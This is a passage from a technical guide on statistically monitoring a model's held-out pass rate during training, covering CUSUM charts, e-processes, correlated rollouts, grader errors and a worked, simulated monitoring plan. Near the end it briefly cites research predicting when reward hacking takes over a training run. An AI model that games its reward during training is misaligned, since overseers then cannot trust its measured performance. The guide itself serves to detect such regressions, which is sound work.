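On MMLU-Pro, continuous validity multiplied the required sample by 2.15. In the sample-size formula, this corresponds to a threshold of about 3.27 standard errors instead of 1.96. (The median saving of 2.15 from pairing, in the same paper, is a separate result.)

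The multiplier depends on the significance level, the power and the bets. It also depends on the amount of data, because a longer stream offers more chances of a false alarm. With Kotawala's bets and 80% power at the final look, the normal approximation gives a multiplier of about 2.1 when 100 answers differ between the models and about 2.8 when 10,000 do.

Comparing sample sizes directly also overstates how many extra questions repeated checking requires. In Kotawala's simulations, the e-process stopped after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions, on average, as the fixed test needed. But it found the difference in 97% to 100% of trials, while the fixed test's sample size was chosen to give 80% power. Raising the fixed test's power to 97% would require 1.9 times as many questions.

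Kotawala reports that continuous validity left one more pair of models unresolved because their results did not cross the stricter threshold, but the published counts suggest that they did. One model alone was right on 1,680 questions and the other alone on 1,454, which puts the e-process at about 80, four times the threshold. The pair is unresolved only in the sense that 80% power would require 5,787 × 2.15, or about 12,442, questions, slightly more than the test's 12,032.

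### When the marks are correlated

An e-process doesn't require independent observations, but each multiplier must average at most 1 given everything the team has already seen. Several rollouts of one prompt violate this condition. With a ρ of 0.4, a rollout that follows a failure on the same prompt passes only 39% of the time, so its average multiplier is about 1.06. Even this small excess can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee if it recurs over a long run.

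The CUSUM is just as vulnerable. Suppose each check is one training step with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. If the team set h = 5.4 and scored all 512 rollouts as independent, it would expect an average run length of about 1,300 steps but get about 18. Dividing each step's score by the design effect of 3.8 brings the run length back to about 1,300, and the CUSUM then takes about 8 steps to detect the fall.

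Mousavi and Reynolds show that even weak correlation between successive outputs makes false alarms more frequent. Their standard CUSUM averaged 29,249 outputs between false alarms when the outputs were independent, 18,465 when the correlation was 0.05, and 6,988 when it was 0.20. They also derived a CUSUM whose scores depend on the previous output. With a correlation of 0.20 and similar false-alarm rates, it detected a doubling of the failure rate about 20% faster than the standard CUSUM.

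Batching by prompt is simpler and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The team averages each prompt's rollouts and multiplies the wealth once per prompt by

1 + λ × (0.65 − the prompt's average pass rate)

The team must choose λ, the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/0.35 before seeing the result. If new prompts average 65%, the multiplier averages 1 however strongly the rollouts agree. When prompts share a source, all prompts from that source should be treated as one batch. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does this with groups of related test items, betting on each group's average score.

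For charts that plot separate proportions, the Laney p′ chart estimates the extra variation from the data. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the steps:

1. Divide each proportion's distance from the overall average by its ordinary standard error.
2. Average the absolute differences between successive results and divide by 1.128.
3. Multiply the width of the ordinary three-standard-error limits by that number.

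For 512 correlated rollouts per step, the multiplier should be close to √3.8, or 1.95. Without it, each step would have about a 12% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.3%. Hospital data have the same problem. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, a chart of 41 hospitals flagged several as unusual, but it flagged only two after a correction for extra variation.

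Laney's method relies on differences between neighbouring steps, so it underestimates variation that persists from one step to the next. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the limits would be about 29% too narrow. Batching by prompt can't remove this correlation, because the model's true pass rate changes over time. The team can allow for small movements by testing whether the rate has fallen below, say, 63% instead of 65%. Li uses a similar margin of five points. A wider margin reduces false alarms but makes small falls harder to detect.

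### When the baseline is an estimate

Suppose the true baseline is 65% and the team estimated it from 1,000 prompts, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the estimate was 66.5%, a CUSUM set to detect a five-point fall from that estimate would run for an average of about 60 checks before a false alarm, instead of 1,200. If the estimate was 63.5%, false alarms would be much rarer, but detecting a real fall to 60% would take about 8 checks instead of 4. An e-process has the same weakness because its guarantee applies to the baseline the team entered, which may differ from the true one.

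Mousavi and Reynolds assume enough initial data to ignore this error. A team without that much data can run the earlier checkpoint alongside the current one on every fresh batch of prompts. It then bets on the prompts whose marks differ, as Kotawala does. This doubles the rollouts but removes the need to estimate a baseline. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes another option, which detects a change between two unknown rates by using confidence sequences that run backwards from the latest observation.

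The baseline also becomes outdated as the model improves. If the pass rate rises from 65% to 75%, a chart that still uses 65% won't flag a later drop to 68%. The team can reset the baseline at planned points by measuring the new rate on fresh prompts and restarting the chart at zero. Resetting after a disappointing result would make the drop part of the new baseline, and very frequent resets would hide a slow decline. Each reset also starts a new test. Ten separate periods with a 5% false-alarm rate each would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the team should divide the 5% among them.

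### Several graders and task types

A team may want a separate chart for each grader or task type, but more charts mean more false alarms. If ten independent charts each have an average run length of 600 checks, the first false alarm on any of them arrives after about 60 checks on average. Even using two charts on one series makes false alarms more frequent. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a chart for worsening newborn health averaged 1,730 births between false alarms and one for improvement averaged 1,030, but together they averaged 650.

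One combined chart avoids the extra alarms but can miss a change confined to one task type. Suppose 300 prompts per check cover ten task types equally, and the pass rate on one type falls from 65% to 40%. The overall rate drops by only 2.5 points, and the combined CUSUM takes about 17 checks to signal. A separate chart for that type, tuned to a fall of that size, would take about 3, even with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms across ten charts. In Li's experiments, separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic that a combined monitor never detected.

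Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show how to set thresholds for many e-detectors at once. They point out that any method with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed, and every change reported at that moment is false. They therefore limit errors relative to the time spent monitoring. For K series, a planned length of H checks and an error allowance q, the Bonferroni version reports every series whose detector reaches

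K × H/q

With ten task types, 30 checks and a 5% false-alarm allowance, the threshold is 6,000, compared with 600 for a single series. The detector's total grows roughly exponentially after a change, so the tenfold higher threshold delays detection by only about 1.4 checks if each series gets 300 prompts per check. Dividing the same 300 prompts among the ten series delays detection more.

Their other version limits the expected share of reports that are false, rather than the number of false reports. It reports r series if the r highest totals all reach K × H/(q × r). It would therefore report three task types with totals of 2,500, although none reaches 6,000. This suits a team that expects one exploit to affect several task types and can tolerate an occasional false report.

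The series don't have to be independent, but each detector's guarantee must hold given the results from all of them. This matters when several graders mark the same outputs. If a cheap grader's marks arrive first, they help predict the expensive grader's marks, so the expensive grader's multipliers may no longer average 1 given what the team knows. The team can avoid this by updating all the detectors together once every grader has marked the batch.

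An alarm may also mean that the grader has changed rather than the product it grades. To check for this, Li keeps a fixed set of human-rated answers and has the current grader re-score some of them throughout. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores points to the grader. With 200 such answers and a re-scoring at every fifth position in the stream, the method detected a real grader update in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 answers and a re-scoring at every twentieth position, it detected the update in only 4 of 60. When Li simulated a harsher grader with the smaller set, the main monitor usually signalled first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

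## A complete plan, worked through and tested by simulation

A team is about to train a model for 600 steps, with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt at each step. Every 20 steps, it will run the current checkpoint on a held-out set and mark the outputs with a held-out grader, for a total of 30 checks. At the start, 65% of the model's outputs should pass, and the team wants an alarm if that share falls to 60%. It will accept a 5% chance of at least one false alarm during the run.

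The team uses the same held-out prompts for every check and compares each result with the starting checkpoint's. It takes 8 rollouts of each prompt at the start but only one at each later check, because every comparison depends on the baseline. It averages the latest three checks to reduce noise.

For planning, the team assumes a ρ of 0.4, an r of 0.3, and a grader with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It also assumes that the model's true pass rate varies during training with a standard deviation of half a point and a φ of 0.9 between steps. Heineman and colleagues reported a 1.7-point range across 30 checkpoints, which would imply a standard deviation of roughly half a point.

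### Applying the corrections in order

Each row adds one correction or design choice to the rows above it.

| Correction or choice | Held-out prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Different prompts at two checkpoints, perfect grader, one comparison | 1,468 |
| Same prompts at both checkpoints | 1,028 |
| Grader errors, which shrink the measured fall to 3.75 points | 2,029 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt for the baseline | 1,230 |
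| Average of three checks | 584 |
| Stricter threshold for 30 checks | 1,182 |
| Wandering of the model's true pass rate | 1,260 |

The threshold for 30 checks is a true multiplier. It roughly doubles the requirement whatever the other choices are.

Grader errors raised the number of prompts required by a factor of 1.68 when each checkpoint used different prompts. Applying the same factor when both checkpoints share prompts would raise the requirement from 1,028 to 1,729, which is too low. The correct figure is 2,029, because random grading mistakes also lower the correlation between the two marks on a prompt from 0.30 to 0.18. The team should therefore recalculate the variance with the grader's errors included.

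The wandering of the pass rate comes last because more prompts can't reduce it. The team subtracts its variance from the total variance allowed for the comparison, as it did earlier with the training side's variance. Here the wandering takes up only about 6% of the total. If the true rate wandered by two points instead of half a point, the wandering would take up the entire total, and no held-out set would be large enough.

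### Counting the same dependence twice

Some corrections overlap, and applying both makes the plan needlessly large:

- If the team estimates ρ and r from graded marks, the estimates already include the grader's random mistakes. It should use them with the graded pass rates (68.75% and 65%) and add no further grading noise.
- If the team averages each prompt's rollouts before calculating a standard error, it should not also multiply by the design effect for rollouts.
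- If the team calculates a standard error clustered by source, that error already covers related prompts and repeated rollouts within each source.
- The stricter threshold needs no further allowance for overlapping windows or the shared baseline, but φ still affects the standard error of each three-check average.

The plan takes one prompt from each source, so it needs no source correction. If it took five prompts per source and the entire fall in pass rate occurred in a fifth of the sources, it would need about 20% more prompts.

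### The finished plan

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target | True held-out pass rate falls from 65% to 60%, two-sided test |
| Schedule | 600 steps, with a check every 20 steps |
| Prompts | 1,260 fixed prompts, one per source |
| Rollouts per prompt (K) | 8 for the baseline, 1 at each check |
| ρ and r | 0.4 and 0.3 for true correctness, 0.24 and 0.18 for graded marks |
| φ | 0.9 between steps, which leaves 0.12 between checks |
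| Grader error | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 80%, checked with new human labels at steps 0, 300 and 600 |
| Window | Latest three checks, so the first possible alarm is at step 60 |
| Threshold | Graded pass rate 2.96 points above or below the baseline |
| Expected delay | Just under 60 steps for a sudden five-point fall |
| After an alarm | Compare the starting and current checkpoints on 383 sealed prompts, 8 rollouts each |

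The checks and the baseline take 47,880 rollouts, about 16% as many as training. One rollout per check is cheapest because the team pays for each prompt once and then uses it 31 times. With two rollouts per check, 912 prompts would be enough, but the total would rise to about 62,000 rollouts.

The training rollouts don't trigger alarms in this plan, because the model has trained on those prompts. After an alarm, the team can re-grade the rollouts from the latest 20 steps with the held-out grader to see whether performance has also fallen on training prompts.

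The team should fix the plan before the run. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing model performance across languages, requires freezing the sample sizes, margins and number of simulations before the main experiment. After the run, the team can add its measured ρ, r and φ to the table. Kotawala recommends reporting the measured difference, the test, the minimum detectable effect and any correction for multiple comparisons, and publishing the mark for every item so that others can check the result.

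### Simulating the whole run

The formulas rely on approximations, and a simulation can show whether these hold when all the corrections apply at once. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe the general method in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and provide starter code in *NLP power analysis*. The researcher generates artificial data with a known effect, applies the planned test, and repeats this many times. Power is the share of repeats in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

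For this plan, the program would do the following:

1. Give each of the 1,260 prompts a random number u between 0 and 1. Convert it to a pass probability by finding the point below which a share u of a beta distribution lies. Parameters of 0.975 and 0.525 give a mean of 0.65 and a ρ of 0.4.
2. Generate 8 rollouts per prompt. Let the grader pass 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, and record the average as the baseline.
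3. Replace u for a random quarter of the prompts, which lowers r to 0.3. In a real run these changes would build up gradually.
4. At each step, multiply the previous wandering of the pass rate by 0.9 and add a normal random number with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The wandering then has a standard deviation of half a point.
5. At every 20th step, set the mean m to 0.65 plus the wandering, minus any fall being tested. Recalculate the pass probabilities using beta parameters of 1.5m and 1.5(1 − m), then generate and grade one rollout per prompt.
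6. From the third check onwards, average the latest three checks and signal if the result is at least 2.96 points from the baseline.
7. Repeat the run 10,000 times without a fall and count the runs with an alarm. Then repeat it with a fall at a random step, counting earlier alarms as false and recording the delay of later ones.

A normal approximation of the whole procedure gives results to compare with the program's output.

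| Simulated run | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| No fall | An alarm in 2% to 3% of runs |
| Sudden five-point fall | An alarm within three checks in 80% of runs, and within five in 90% |
| Steady decline of one point per check | An alarm by the sixth check in just over 80% of runs |
| Five-point fall while specificity drops from 80% to 71% | Almost no alarms |

The false-alarm rate is below 5% because the threshold assumes 30 independent checks, but the actual checks share a baseline and their windows mostly overlap. The team could use the simulation to lower the threshold to about 2.7 points, which would raise the chance of an alarm within three checks to about 86%. It should confirm the new threshold on a separate batch of simulated runs.

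The last row shows the plan's main weakness, which is why the plan includes human labels. Even with 5,000 graded outputs, detecting the fall takes about 900 human labels per checkpoint.

The program should also run with less favourable assumptions. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.3, for example, the false-alarm rate roughly doubles, to about 5%. For this reason, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing which brands language models recommend, repeats its power simulation over a grid of assumed values.

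A power estimate from simulation has its own sampling error. *The Dice Roll Method* used 200 repeats for each setting, so an estimate of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 points. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used 300 and reported 87% power, with an interval from 83% to 91%. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of four language-model graders, used 1,000, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points at 80%. False-alarm rates need more repeats because they are small. With 10,000 repeats, an estimate of 5% has a margin of about 0.4 points.

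Leaving out a source of variation makes the simulated power too high. Card and colleagues simulated studies in which people rate a model's text, and included differences between raters as well as between texts. They concluded that the most common design at a 2019 conference, with three raters and 100 items, typically had too little power to detect differences smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Chandrahas's evalci library can also simulate power and has a setting for difficulty that two models share, but Chandrahas describes the setting as only indicative. The library's power function does not cover a series of checks during training.

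### Testing the plan on real logs

A simulation can show whether the plan works under its assumptions, but it can't test the assumptions themselves. The simplest way to test them is to measure an unchanged checkpoint repeatedly, generating and grading new rollouts each time.

The marks on individual prompts can change a lot even when the overall rate barely moves. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a repeat, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. Under this plan, two single-rollout runs of the same checkpoint should differ on about 33% of the graded marks, or roughly 380 to 445 of the 1,260 prompts. The pass rates from ten repeats should have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, though it could fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 by chance.

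Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, ran a no-change test on the logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 real users. They randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. A test that treated every turn of conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. When they grouped the data by user and set the thresholds using half of the splits, the false-alarm rate on the remaining splits was 4.5%.

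They also tested whether their method could detect real problems by inserting faults, such as blank answers, into one half of the logs. The failure rate, normally 3.6%, had to rise by 3.2 points before the method detected the change 80% of the time. For repeated user requests, the rise had to be 18.1 points. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not enough to show that a plan is useful.

A team can do the same with its own logs by changing about one in 18 graded passes to a fail, which lowers the graded pass rate by the plan's 3.75 points. It should also try concentrating the changes in a fifth of the sources, because real faults may cluster. Ren and Ahn acknowledge this possibility, but they inserted their faults at random across users.

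The team tests the planned sample size by resampling from the logs. It draws whole prompts with replacement, keeping all the rollouts and checks for each prompt together, and applies the alarm rule to each new sample. If several prompts share a source, it draws whole sources instead. When Kotawala varied the sample size in the resampling check described earlier, power dropped to between 69% and 72% with a fifth fewer questions than recommended and rose to 88% or 89% with a fifth more. If power hardly changes with the number of prompts, the team has probably missed some noise that all the prompts share.

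Finally, the team can replay earlier runs by applying the alarm rule to their saved checks in order. Replay includes the real changes in the pass rate between checkpoints, which repeated checks of one checkpoint leave out. But few teams have enough runs to confirm a low false-alarm rate this way. Ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and it would take 59 such runs to show that the rate is below 5%.

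The simulation can also use more realistic changes drawn from earlier runs. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks each prompt's chances of producing a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from past runs how each training batch changes those chances. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of predictions from five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. However, the simulator needs runs with hacks already labelled, and it applies only to the same pool of prompts.

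Pilot data are better for estimating variance than for choosing the target. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) planned its main experiments from pilots with 100 items. For one model, the pilot found an effect of 3.8 points, which implied a need for about 1,800 items. The main experiment used 300, measured an effect of 6.0 points and just reached significance. Qiu's pilot on mathematics problems used more model calls than the evaluation it was meant to plan (2,560 against 1,600), so it was worthwhile only if later evaluations reused the results. A team that checks many checkpoints can use each run as the pilot for the next.

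### Signs that the plan is wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of an unchanged checkpoint vary by much more than planned | Errors shared by a whole grading batch | Grade each output in a new conversation |
| Many more than a third of marks change between identical runs | A lower ρ than planned, or an inconsistent grader | Re-estimate ρ and recalculate the sample size |
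| Nearly every check is above the baseline, or nearly every one is below it | An error in the baseline, or an early change in the model | Measure the starting checkpoint again |
| Resampling sources gives a larger standard error than resampling prompts | Related prompts | Add sources |
| Sealed prompts repeatedly fail to confirm alarms | A threshold that is too low, or a small fall | Test the threshold on unchanged checkpoints |
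| Human labels show a fall but the graded rate is steady | A change in the grader's errors | Use the human labels to measure the pass rate |

Researchers may notice mistakes in a plan only after collecting the data. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) based its sample size on a pilot that ran each task once per model, and treated every pair of results as independent. The full experiment ran each task 13 times. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, and at the upper end 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one.

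### When the budget is too small

If 1,260 prompts are too many, the team can average six checks instead of three. This reduces the requirement to 884 prompts, but the average then takes longer, 120 steps, to reflect the full fall. Alternatively, the team can target a ten-point fall, which would take only about 310 prompts.

Extra rollouts help only up to a point. With 300 prompts, the plan can detect a fall of about 10 points. Taking 8 rollouts per prompt at each check would reduce that to 7.2 points, and taking unlimited rollouts at both the baseline and each check would reduce it to 5.1.

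Pricing these options first helps in choosing between them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) used 27 independent series of revisions to study AI agents that revise the software around them. The experiment could detect an average change as small as about 6.4 points. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost an extra $145,000, and even unlimited repeats would have lowered the detectable change only to 5.9 points. Running 126 series would have cost about $85,000 and lowered it to about three points.

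If human labels are the main expense, the team may not need to label every prompt. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, labels only cases where two versions of a model give different answers, since identical answers must be both right or both wrong. In tests on replayed data, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random. The saving would be smaller in the running example, because about a third of prompts change between right and wrong, and at least those would need labels. The method suits short answers that a program can compare, and its guarantees don't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge.

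If none of these options is feasible, the team should state in the plan, before training starts, the smallest fall it can detect. With 300 prompts and one rollout per check, that is ten points, so a run without an alarm would be poor evidence against a five-point fall.
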